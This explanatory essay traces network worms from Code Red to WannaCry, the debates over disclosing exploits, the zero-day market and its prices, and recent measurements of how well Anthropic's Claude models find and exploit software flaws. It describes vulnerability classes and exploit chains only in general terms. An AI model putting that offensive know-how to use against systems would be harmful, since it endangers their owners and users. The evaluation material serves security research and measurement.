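Service Pack 2 also turned on a firewall that blocked unrequested traffic from the network. Windows XP had included one since 2001, but it was off by default and many users never noticed it. *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) reports that Microsoft decided to turn it on in new copies within days of Blaster's appearance. Russ Cooper, a long-standing critic of the company, said Microsoft had never before changed the default settings of a product already on sale. Service Pack 2 made the same change for existing customers who installed the update.

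eWeek's *Windows XP SP2* included the claim that the firewall would have protected all Windows XP users from Nimda, Blaster and Sasser if they had turned it on. This is right for Blaster and Sasser, which attacked machines directly over the network. It is too strong for Nimda, which also spread by e-mail and through infected websites that users visited themselves.

Microsoft also made it harder to attack machines that the firewall did not cover. Blaster had exploited a Windows service that accepted connections from anyone. In the new version, this service refused anonymous connections even if a program did not request that protection, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *XP SP2* (2004).

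Home routers had a similar effect, although most people bought them to share an Internet connection between several computers. A router passes on replies to messages that those computers have sent, and normally drops anything else. A worm that tries random addresses therefore reaches the router but not the computers behind it. Some Internet providers also blocked the types of traffic that recent worms had used, which protected even customers who had taken no precautions.

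If firewalls and routers had hidden nine out of ten vulnerable machines from Code Red, the worm would have spread much more slowly. In its growth equation, K, the number of victims each infected machine finds per hour at first, would have fallen from 1.8 to 0.18, and the early doubling time would have risen from 23 minutes to almost four hours. Administrators would have had days to respond instead of hours. Against a worm as fast as Slammer, hiding the same share would have raised the doubling time from about six seconds to about a minute. That is still too fast for people to react, but the worm would not have reached the hidden machines.

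These barriers protected only against attacks from outside the network. An employee's laptop could pick up a worm at home, and once it was connected to the company's network, the worm could still spread quickly inside. In 2003 Microsoft announced plans to let its server software inspect such machines before admitting them, but a company had to set this up itself.

### Memory protections

Protections that software makers had mostly ignored in the 1990s became standard in Windows. Microsoft's compiler could automatically add a check value next to a program's return address, as StackGuard had done. Data Execution Prevention marks memory meant for data so that the processor will not run anything stored there. Solar Designer had offered a version of this idea for Linux in 1997.

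Such protections could still break existing programs, but after the worms Microsoft accepted that risk. US-CERT warned that Service Pack 2 might harm some programs and told users to back up their data before installing it, but recommended it to everyone with Windows XP. By 2004 many customers had seen the kind of attacks that such protections could prevent, whereas in the 1990s they had seen only the broken programs.

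A third protection, which Microsoft added in Windows Vista, places parts of a program at random positions in memory. An attacker whose exploit depends on those positions has to guess them. With 256 equally likely layouts, each attempt would have a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding and would usually crash the program if it failed. That would divide a worm's K by 256. The protection hinders an attacker much less if they can retry many times or find out the layout first. Vista did not reach most users until 2007, so this protection cannot explain why the large worms stopped after 2004.

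### The dispute over published exploits

The worms also reopened the argument about how much security researchers should publish. Critics blamed eEye for Code Red, although it had told Microsoft about the flaw in May 2001 and waited for the patch before publishing the details. In PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned* (2001), Richard Smith of the Privacy Foundation said eEye had published too much, first about the flaw and then about the worm. He thought eEye's analysis of the first, slow version had helped someone build the faster one. He also pointed out that eEye sold a product to protect the web server that Code Red attacked.

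Marc Maiffret of eEye replied that administrators needed the details to check that the patch worked and to update the systems that detect attacks. He added that a nearly identical worm had appeared in February, before eEye published anything. That worm exploited an older flaw and had turned up at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Tim Toole, one of the administrators who found it there, thought its author had waited for a new flaw and then adapted the worm. If so, the author already had the idea for Code Red, and eEye's disclosure supplied the flaw that made it successful.

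Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (October 2001) that researchers had helped the people who wrote Code Red, Nimda and three smaller worms by publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. Some of the worm writers had copied published code and even file names. Culp wrote that an administrator does not need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. He also argued that publishing exploits did not get people to patch, since the worms spread even though fixes had existed for up to a year. He warned that software makers would become less open if openness always led to attacks.

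He thought researchers should still discuss flaws, but should first tell the maker and wait for the patch, then explain which products were affected and what users could do. He admitted that this would not end worms, but thought it would make them harder to write.

eWeek's editorial *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes, and said the company had a response centre but no prevention centre. A commentator named Edwards replied more cautiously in an article archived by the University of Fribourg. He thought Microsoft's new security programme should help, but that a new agreement on disclosure might be "going a bit too far too soon".

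Culp was right that the worm writers had copied published work. The secrecy he proposed could have stopped people able to copy an exploit but not write one. It would have done less against skilled attackers, who could learn about a flaw by studying its patch, as Robert Graham's team later did with the Blaster flaw.

In May 2002 David Litchfield, a British researcher, was testing the security of a bank in Frankfurt when he found the flaw that Slammer would later exploit. He reported it to Microsoft, which released a patch in July. In August he demonstrated an exploit at the Black Hat conference, published the code and warned that the flaw could lead to the next big worm. Slammer's author used his code as a template for the worm, which appeared in January 2003.

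Litchfield changed his mind several times in the following days. At first he said he would probably stop publishing such code, according to *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post* (Smith, 2003), a message posted to Bugtraq. On 29 January he wrote on the same list that he was undecided. He thought the worm's author could have managed without his code, which had saved only about 20 minutes, but he worried that a future worm might disable emergency telephone services and kill someone. He also wondered whether to discuss another flaw he was due to present in February.

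More than 100 people replied, all asking him to continue. *Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions* (Fisher, 2003) reports that he then planned to decide case by case whether to publish exploits, and to do so only after a grace period. By 5 February, according to *Slammer* (Leyden, 2003), he had concluded that publishing such code did more good than harm.

The replies came from people who cared enough about the question to write to him, many of them probably Bugtraq readers, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary users wanted. He also had a reason to play down his part, and his estimate of 20 minutes holds only if the worm's author was about as skilled as he was. Moore and colleagues had judged the author's skill decent but unremarkable. In his favor, his code had been public for almost six months before anyone used it in a large worm, and every owner could have installed the patch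 in that time. But in *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, Litchfield guessed from his tests of customers' networks that nine in ten of these database servers were unpatched before the worm, and only one in ten afterwards. If that is roughly right, most owners installed the patch only after the worm, despite his warning and demonstration.

### How coordinated disclosure became normal

By 2001, most researchers already reported flaws to the software's maker before publishing them. Some gave the maker only a week, and the Bulgarian researcher Georgi Guninski sometimes gave 24 hours, though he usually published a workaround too. Coordinated disclosure, as it is now called, became the usual practice in the following years. The finder reports a flaw privately, the maker prepares a patch, and they publish together on an agreed date.

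Both sides had reasons to accept this. The monthly schedule gave finders a natural date to publish, and they still got public credit. Makers had a better chance of learning about flaws before attackers did, and began to treat finders less like enemies. In 2005 Microsoft invited outside researchers to its first Blue Hat conference to speak to the executives and engineers whose products they had been attacking. By 2022 Microsoft had examined more than 70,000 possible flaws that outsiders had reported this way over twenty years.

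Rescorla's results supported part of the practice. Publishing a flaw before a patch exists most harms careful administrators, who would install the patch at once but have to wait for it. Few people use a temporary protection, as he found with OpenSSL servers. He also found that nearly everyone who was going to patch had done so within three weeks, so he saw no use in holding back the full details for longer than a month. Many servers would still be vulnerable then, but waiting longer would not change that.

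Supporters of full disclosure repeated their objection that software makers would be slow without public pressure. Microsoft had taken about a month to patch the Code Red flaw and two months to patch Litchfield's. A delay that long is reasonable if nobody else has found the flaw, but nobody can be sure of that. If the maker also withholds the exploit after releasing the patch, administrators have no easy way to check that the patch works, and they have a harder time persuading managers that the danger is real.

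Coordinated disclosure also did not stop people from publishing exploits once a patch was out. A Microsoft manager told eWeek that at least three exploits for the flaw that Sasser used were circulating on security mailing lists before the worm appeared.

### Why the large worms stopped

eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era*, published in August 2006, called Sasser the last great network worm, but Schneier on Security's *Attack Trends* had forecast ever more complex worms in 2005. New Windows flaws that a worm could have used became known after Sasser. Exploits for them usually appeared within a day or two, and malicious programs using those exploits followed a day or two later, but none of these programs became a large worm.

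Attackers were therefore writing exploits for published Windows flaws faster in 2006 than in 2001. Microsoft's improvements may have made new flaws harder to find, but they had not made the ones it announced hard to exploit. This counts against the idea that the large worms stopped because exploits had become too difficult to develop. James Forshaw, a longtime Windows researcher, wrote in 2022 that exploitable bugs were definitely harder to find than twenty years earlier, though there were more places to look. But he was describing a change over two decades, and the worms stopped within two years.

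Faster patching is not a sufficient explanation either. If malicious programs appeared two to four days after a patch, owners had only that long to install it. Fewer than a quarter of the servers Rescorla studied were fixed even in the first week, which would hardly have slowed a worm. Patching could have made a large difference only if automatic updates reached most home computers within a few days.

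A better explanation is that machines were hidden behind firewalls. Sasser appeared in April 2004, and Service Pack 2 began to put Windows XP computers behind a firewall four months later. The Bozori worm of August 2005 was a useful test, because it spread by itself as Blaster and Sasser had done. iTnews' *Virus writers and hackers change tactics* describes sudden outbreaks inside large companies, but no global epidemic and no reports from individual users. This fits a worm that could occasionally get past a company's firewall but could not reach most computers from outside. However, the flaw Bozori exploited mainly exposed Windows 2000, which was more common in offices than in homes, and that could have produced much the same pattern.

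The rival explanation is that attackers lost interest in large worms because they had found ways to make money. Someone who rents out hijacked machines to send spam doesn't want the machines' owners to notice, but a worm that slows down the whole Internet is noticed within minutes. Kaspersky's *Where have all those malware epidemics gone?* makes this argument and adds that Slammer and the other global worms made no profit. In InternetNews' *Cyber Criminals Prove Elusive*, the security company F-Secure named for-profit virus writing as one of the main trends of 2004.

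Some attackers' aims changed, but that does not explain what happened to the others, who had never wanted money. It took only one of them to release a worm. Fear of arrest may have discouraged some. Sasser's author, a German student, released it around his eighteenth birthday, and police arrested him on 7 May 2004, after Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward, according to slides from the University of Texas at Austin. Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure said that almost everyone the police caught that year was a hobbyist or a teenager, and that the professionals were still free. The people most likely to release a worm for fun were therefore also the most likely to go to court. But Morris's conviction in 1990 had not deterred the people who wrote the later worms.

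The 2008 worm Conficker suggests that large worms did not become rare only because more machines were hidden from the internet. It exploited many computers that lacked an available Windows patch, then behaved much like an ordinary botnet, according to eWeek's *As Conficker Turns, Botnets Burn*. Estimates of its size ranged from 200,000 to 15 million machines. Even the low figure is more than half the size of Code Red, so firewalls and automatic updates had not made large worms impossible. Hidden machines probably explain why a worm like Bozori, which might have spread worldwide in 2003, stayed local in 2005. Attackers' goals are an easier explanation for why so few worms on Conficker's scale were attempted.

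Better measurements could separate the two explanations. One is the number of machines that a stranger could reach and exploit on the day each new Windows flaw became public. If that number fell from tens of millions in 2003 to a few hundred thousand in 2006, hidden and patched machines would be enough to explain the change. If it stayed in the millions, attackers must have held back. Records of bots that exploited the same flaws would also help, because a botnet that had quietly captured a million machines through a single network flaw would prove that a worm could have reached them. A count of failed worms would show how many people were still trying. Hidden machines should make most attempts fail early, while a change of motive should make attempts rare.

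## Twenty years of costly exploits, 2005 to 2025

In the years after Sasser, exploits for well-protected software became specialist products with a market of their own. Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, described the change in a conference presentation, *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (2019), as a move from overruns that were easy to exploit to "complex-and-expensive chains of multiple exploits". Attackers need such chains against modern web browsers, for example, because a browser runs each page in a sandbox with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes control inside the sandbox still needs a second flaw to get out, and perhaps a third to get around a mitigation.

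The idea of a twenty-year equilibrium depends partly on this cost.

### What it took to make an exploit

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND, covers 207 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart gave the group the pseudonym BUSBY and thought its collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold.

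Once somebody had found a flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to develop an exploit, based on the 159 exploits with recorded development times. It finished 71% of them within a month, and the slowest took 955 days. The teams that Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that finding a usable flaw took about a month. At a salary of $150,000 plus 40% in overheads, the two stages together cost about $30,000 in labour.

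Most exploits sold to governments went for $50,000 to $100,000, so Ablon and Bogart concluded that labour made up the smaller part of the price. But their $30,000 estimate for labour leaves out searches that found nothing. If only one search in three succeeded, labour would come to about $64,000, which is within that price range.

Few people could do this work, even though it took only three weeks. The records attribute 204 exploits to 21 researchers, and 92 of those to just three people. Another team told Ablon and Bogart that each of its researchers produced about four finished exploits a year.

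Mitigations changed which flaws the group exploited more than how fast it worked. After software makers protected the stack, the group turned to the heap, another area of memory, which was harder to exploit but had fewer protections at the time. By 2010 the heap had more protections too, but Ablon and Bogart found no change in how long the group took to write a memory-corruption exploit. These experts could learn to get around the mitigations. Less skilled attackers may have been hindered much more, but the group's records cover only experts.

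### How long an exploit lasted

A zero-day exploit loses much of its value when someone else publishes the flaw it uses. Ablon and Bogart could track 127 exploits, and by March 2016 outsiders had published the flaws behind 63 of them. They estimated an average life before publication of 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about 18 months. They expected another quarter to last more than nine and a half years, though they had observed only three for at least nine years.

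The study's best-known result is that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. The exploits' average life of 6.9 years implies a higher yearly risk, about 13.5% if the risk is the same every year. About one in five of the exploits (26 of 127) died in their first year. The 5.7% is lower because it is the median of the yearly rates, and because the stockpile includes exploits whose fate Ablon and Bogart could not establish. Buyers of new exploits would have been unwise to count on a risk that low.

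The study also provides little evidence about which flaws rival governments have found. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the sample is small and possibly unusual, and that it records when flaws became public, not when another secret group found them. Two intelligence agencies could have exploited the same flaw for years without the overlap appearing in these figures.

Even so, a life of several years gave owners a reason to use an exploit sparingly, since every use might reveal it.

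### What buyers advertised and what they paid

Brokers buy exploits from researchers and sell them on, mostly to governments, and some publish the prices they offer. In 2016 the broker Zerodium raised its offer for a way into a fully updated iPhone from $500,000 to $1.5 million, Fortune (2016) reported. It later offered $2 million, according to Dark Reading's *Zerodium Ups Ante for Zero-Day Exploits, Especially in iOS*. A competitor, Crowdfense, offered $3 million in 2019 for exploits that took over a phone without any action by its owner. By 2024 it was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, 9to5Mac reported. Security Affairs attributed the increase to the products becoming more secure.

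These are advertisements, and they exaggerate. Zerodium's founder told Ars Technica that he paid up to $1.5 million for an iPhone exploit and $200,000 for an Android one because the iPhone's software was about 7.5 times harder to exploit. The first price is exactly 7.5 times the second, so he may have worked out the difficulty from his own price list. The Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for a complete phone exploit, according to SecurityWeek. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an unsigned analysis of the market, calculates from a US court case that exploits sold to this broker actually earned about $162,000 each.

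Exploit prices sometimes fell. Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There Are More iPhone Hacks on the Market* reports that one buyer had started to refuse iPhone exploits because so many were on offer, and that Zerodium had cut one of its prices. A director of Crowdfense agreed that there were more iPhone exploits, but said many were not good enough for intelligence work.

Buyers also had to pay to keep an exploit working. In a separate study, RAND estimated that a programme to maintain at least five working cyber weapons would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years. That is $5 million to $15 million per weapon each year, far more than it costs to write one exploit. The prices are good evidence that ordinary criminals could not afford the best exploits for most of the period, but they don't reliably show how fast the cost rose.

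### Most published flaws went unused

In a 2019 talk in Israel, Miller also said that only 2% to 3% of the flaws that Microsoft patched were exploited within 30 days of the patch, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Microsoft*. BornCity's *Microsoft analysis* (2019) notes that the number of flaws exploited had halved in five years, while the number patched had risen every year. Of the zero-days used against Microsoft's products in 2018, 90% were used in targeted attacks by government spies, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft*.

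Programmers were still making the same mistakes. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reports that about 70% of the flaws Microsoft patched involved unsafe use of memory, and Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) found that this proportion had hardly changed in more than a decade. Miller said mass attacks had become rare because of mitigations, sandboxes and firewalls that were on by default.

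Miller worked for the company whose products he was judging, and Microsoft could count only the attacks that somebody had noticed. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș had shown in 2012 how many attacks people missed. They used records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software, as they explain in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013). The records listed the program files that each computer had downloaded. When Symantec later learned that a file contained an exploit, the researchers could check when the file had first appeared.

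A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone published them, including 11 that had not been known as zero-days. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. Attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 computers each, which fits the idea that they saved zero-days for a few targets.

After these flaws were published, the number of different malicious files exploiting them grew by up to 100,000 times. The number of attacks may have grown less, because a criminal can repackage one exploit in thousands of files. Bilge and Dumitraș doubted that repackaging could explain the whole increase, and thought that other criminals were copying exploits that had proved to work. In the 1990s, the large waves of break-ins had also come after somebody published a script.

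They also found that 42% of flaws came under attack within 30 days of disclosure. This can be consistent with Miller's 2% to 3%, because the 42% appears to cover only flaws that attackers exploited at some point, while Miller counted every flaw that Microsoft patched. If attackers eventually exploit 6% of all flaws, and 42% of those within a month, they exploit about 2.5% of all flaws within a month.

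In 2025, too, attackers exploited few of the flaws that were published. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* reports about 48,000 vulnerabilities published that year, about 4,000 of them rated "critical". CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added about 240 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. That is one for every 200 published flaws, or one for every 17 critical ones. The comparison is rough because CISA also adds older and less severe flaws, and its catalogue is incomplete. But even if attackers had exploited five times as many flaws as CISA added, they would have left more than 97% of the year's flaws alone.

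Chauvin explains the gap mainly by attackers' lack of time. The cost of writing exploits cannot be the whole reason, because many were available for free. Unit 42's *State of Exploit Development* found that half of 11,079 exploits in a public archive had appeared within a month of the patch. Attackers also had little need for variety, because an attacker who can already get into enough places with a few old exploits gains little from another. Even experienced military and intelligence organisations mainly use known exploits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*.

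### When attacks spread widely

Several large incidents interrupted this pattern. Microsoft released a patch in October 2008 for the flaw that the Conficker worm began exploiting in November, so the worm is better evidence of slow patching, and of how long its effects can last, than of what a zero-day can do. Bilge and Dumitraș use it as a zero-day example because it infected about 370,000 of the computers in their records before anyone detected it there. Ablon and Bogart cite a finding that nearly a million machines still had the worm six years later.

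The Heartbleed flaw, which became public in April 2014, was in OpenSSL, the encryption software whose users Rescorla had studied in 2002. It let a stranger read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or the secret keys that protect a website's traffic. The attacker did not have to take control of the program, so protections against takeover did not help, and an exploit took little skill to write. Within days of the flaw's publication, someone had used it to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency, although Ablon and Bogart wrote that there were no known attacks using it. Heartbleed showed that one mistake in a free component could expose a large part of the web, even at a time when breaking into a phone was expensive.

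In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed to take over Windows computers through their file-sharing service. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many machines still lacked it on 12 May, when a worm called WannaCry began using the exploit to spread. WannaCry locked people's files and demanded payment in Bitcoin. It infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Thirteen years after Sasser, large worms were evidently still possible when an expensive exploit became free and enough machines were unpatched. Ablon and Bogart's rediscovery rates don't cover leaks like this one, because nobody had to find the flaw a second time.

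NotPetya followed on 27 June, spreading through an update for a Ukrainian accounting program. The United States and Britain later attributed it to Russian military intelligence. Inside a company, the malware used the same leaked exploit, but it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could lead to the loss of many patched ones. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. A government that wanted to cause damage did not need to make a profit, so the costs that discouraged criminals did not restrain it.

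Attackers sometimes used zero-days widely instead of saving them for a few targets. In early 2021 a Chinese group that Microsoft called Hafnium was exploiting unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's mail server. Around the time of the patch in March, intruders broke into tens of thousands of these servers. Healey writes that the campaign was so severe that a court allowed US law enforcement to enter victims' computers and remove the intruders' software. The move to mass attacks makes sense, because attackers have little reason to save an exploit that a patch will soon make less useful.

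Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker could send a short piece of text, and a program that recorded it would fetch and run the attacker's code. This was a logic bug, so the mitigations against memory corruption did not stop it, and almost anyone could exploit it. Many owners did not know which of their programs contained Log4j, so they had to find it before they could patch it. Some also had to wait for the makers of other products to patch them.

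These cases show that some software remained easy to attack despite the high prices paid for some exploits. Exploits were expensive for phones, browsers and recent versions of Windows, whose makers had spent years adding protections. Exploits for other systems could still be easy to write, and a leak could make even an expensive exploit available to everybody.

### How cryptocurrency made attacks pay

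The biggest change in attackers' behaviour came from cryptocurrency and had little to do with software flaws, according to Michał Zalewski, a security researcher who wrote one of the most widely used fuzzing tools. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), he said that Bitcoin had arguably changed companies' security more than anything else in the past fifteen years. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had been a small business because criminals could move only limited sums through services such as Western Union. Cryptocurrency let them collect large sums from companies in other countries.

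This raised v in the condition for a profitable attack, which had been a matter of cents for an ordinary infected computer. Suppose a gang spends $10,000 on each company it attacks, and one company in ten pays $300,000. The gang takes in an average of $30,000 per company, for a profit of $20,000. It can now pay people to explore the victim's network, find the backups and negotiate.

Ransomware gangs didn't need a new exploit for every victim. They could buy access to a company that someone else had already broken into, and Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* found that this trade was displacing the sale of exploits for known flaws. Access cost more than an exploit but left the buyer with less work. Some gangs could also afford zero-days. Security Affairs describes ransomware groups able to pay as much as governments, and a plan to rent exploits to several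 groups. Ransom income could therefore weaken the protection that high exploit prices had given.

Zalewski said that zero-days were generally not how companies got broken into, and that more basic problems did more harm, such as not knowing which machines they owned or failing to patch them. He gave no figures for this ranking, and he was talking about companies, not phones or government secrets, but his view fits the rest of the evidence. The basic problems were not new, but ransomware made them much more profitable to exploit.

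Healey says defenders also became more professional. Security companies sold several layers of protection, and he credits large Chinese espionage campaigns with pushing the industry to improve. An intruder who got past the first barrier was more likely than in the 1990s to meet another, which is one reason gangs needed skilled people as well as exploits.

### Who was left exposed

Automatic updates and better mitigations mostly protected people who used recent products from large companies. Many embedded devices, the small computers inside things like home routers, cameras and industrial machines, had neither. RAND's study of cyber weapons found that mobile phones received minor software updates every 20 days on average, and industrial control systems every 178 days. Chauvin notes that some older devices cannot take updates, and others outlive the projects that maintained their software.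 Ablon and Bogart call a flaw in such a product "immortal", because nobody will ever fix it.

Hospitals have old equipment that they urgently need to keep running. A scanner may depend on an old version of Windows, and the hospital cannot easily switch it off for a day to test an update. Healey lists medical devices and old hospital hardware among the systems that ordinary security products do not cover. When WannaCry forced hospitals to cancel appointments, the disruption affected patients too. A ransomware gang might expect a hospital to pay quickly to avoid such disruption.

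Small firms had ordinary computers but often nobody employed to maintain them. The Exchange attacks affected organisations, many of them small, that ran their own mail servers, but not customers of Microsoft's online mail service. In Chauvin's view, many weakly defended targets were safe only as long as attackers had more profitable things to do.

### How stable the period was

For most of the twenty years, attackers used only a small share of published flaws, and owners often took weeks or longer to install patches. Many owners had good reasons to wait. Cautious administrators feared accidents like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A small number of experts continued to write the exploits for the best-protected products.

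These habits supported one another. Slow patching was tolerable because attackers exploited few flaws, and they exploited few partly because expert time was scarce. But keeping attacks rare took more and more work. One of the podcast's hosts, who had worked on Google Chrome's security, said that few people had their browsers broken into each year, but that attacks would return to early-2000s levels if the work stopped.

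Advertised prices for phone exploits rose severalfold. Google counted 90 zero-days in use in 2025, up from 78 the year before, and DeepStrike's *Zero-Day Exploit Statistics 2025* puts both figures far above the level before 2021. Better detection may account for part of the rise. The biggest change was that criminals who had once rented out hijacked home computers to send spam could now halt a company's work and demand a large ransom.

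Carlini and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that attacks kept the same form from 2006 onward. The narrower claim from 2025, which covered only about ten years, fits the history of cryptocurrency better. Over the full twenty years, defenders patched in the same way and attackers kept using few flaws, but who the attackers were, what they earned and how much damage they did all changed.

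## What AI systems can find and exploit, and what it costs

People used software to find flaws in other programs long before language models could help. The main technique, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it crash. When researchers first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some people worried that attackers would benefit most. Carlini and colleagues write that fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster but are now an essential tool for defenders. Google's OSS-Fuzz project, for example, constantly fuzzes important open-source programs.

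A fuzzer generates inputs without regard to their meaning. If a flaw appears only when a four-byte number has one exact value, a random guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it. Modern fuzzers do better by building on inputs that have already reached new parts of the program, but they still miss flaws that need an unusual combination of conditions. FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every large video service relies on, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs, yet a flaw introduced in 2010 went unnoticed until an AI model found it in 2026. A fuzzer also reports only the crash, so someone still has to work out whether an attacker could use the flaw and how to fix it.

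DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held two contests to automate the rest of this work. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven machines found, exploited and patched software flaws without human help. The programs they worked on were written for the contest and ran on a simplified operating system. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams at a hacking competition and came last.

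The systems in the second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used language models. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs, and patched 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, not counting the two years the teams had spent building their systems. The contest rewarded patches but not exploits, so it did not show how well such systems could attack.

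### Checking what a model has found

Language models often report flaws that do not exist, so their findings are useful only if somebody can check them easily. A program can do the checking for memory corruption. AddressSanitizer, a free tool, adds tests to a program so that it stops as soon as it touches memory it should not. If the model supplies an input that sets off the tool, the bug is real. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and that all were genuine.

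A genuine bug may still be harmless. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 vulnerabilities from two weeks of work with the same model, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. If the 112 bugs came from the same work, only about one in five was a vulnerability. Similarly, the FFmpeg flaw crashes the program but would be hard to turn into an exploit.

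AddressSanitizer cannot catch logic bugs, because they involve no invalid memory access. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found many such bugs, including ways to log in without a password. But Carlini and colleagues say they cannot verify these findings nearly as reliably as memory errors.

Rating severity also takes human judgement. Anthropic hired security contractors to review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. Their rating matched the model's in 89% of cases and was within one level in 98%. This is good agreement, though if the contractors saw the model's rating first, they would have been more likely to match it.

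### Finding improved before exploiting

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in well-tested open-source software. The model was still much worse at writing exploits. Given the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts on the same test and got part of the way in 29 others. These are counts of attempts, not distinct flaws. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to take over a real user's computer.

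Anthropic also ran its models on about 1,000 open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program accepts input. It graded the worst crash in each attempt on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades, one in the third, and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest grades, a little more than twice as many, and took full control of ten fully patched programs.

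The AI system's success depended heavily on the target. In FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the Internet complete control of a file server. It had no human help after the first request, but the protections that would normally have stopped such an exploit did not apply to that piece of code. In Linux, it found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them over the network. It did write nearly a dozen Linux exploits that gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account.

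In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two new academic tests. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, whose company had built Mayhem, designed one of them, ExploitBench, around 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A model receives the flawed version of V8 and the patch, and an automatic grader checks for 16 abilities an attacker would need on the way to full control. Mythos Preview reached full control for 21 of the flaws.

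For one V8 flaw, the known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee said he had once discussed Mythos Preview's approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and that they had quickly dismissed it as too complex.

The other test, ExploitGym, gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 patched flaws from many programs, with the main mitigations switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. That is 17% of the total, but the test's designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws could be exploited in this way, which would mean the model succeeded with about a quarter of the exploitable ones.

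Anthropic studied n-days next. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models 18 recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had to work out from each patch how to trigger the flaw it fixed, then write an exploit. The Windows part was harder because Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code.

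| Test | Skill | Earlier or weaker Claude model | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 attempts on open-source projects | causing a low-grade crash | about 250 to 275 (Opus 4.6) | 595 |
| Same attempts | full control | 0 (Opus 4.6) | 10 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | full control | 0 (all other Claude models) | 21 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | exploit | 15 (Opus 4.6) | 157 |
| 18 Firefox patches | triggering the flaw | 11 (Opus 4.8) | 14 |
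| Same patches | exploit | 2 (Opus 4.8) | 8 |
| 21 Windows patches | triggering the flaw | 15 (Opus 4.8) | 18 |
| Same patches | full control of the machine | 0 (Opus 4.8) | 8 |

The gap between the models is much larger for exploits than for crashes. One likely reason is that a model searching for flaws can fail on 999 of a thousand files and still find one, while an exploit usually takes several steps that must all work. If a model gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time, it completes the exploit in 0.6% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 60% of attempts. Models can retry a failed step, so the real numbers will differ, but steady improvement at each step can still look like a sudden jump in the rate of completed exploits.

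The ExploitBench results fit this explanation. All the models could trigger the flaws, and those from Opus 4.6 onwards could take some of the next steps, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape V8's own sandbox. Carlini and colleagues also say that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to write exploits, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

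Patching is the least measured of the three skills. None of these Anthropic tests measured it, so DARPA's 43 patches for 54 planted flaws are still among the clearest figures. A good patch must remove the flaw and leave everything else working. Rerunning the exploit is a quick way to test whether the flaw is gone, but no automatic check can fully establish that everything else still works, because a program may have uses that its tests do not cover. Maintainers therefore still have to read the patches, even when a model wrote them in minutes.

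### What the cost figures include

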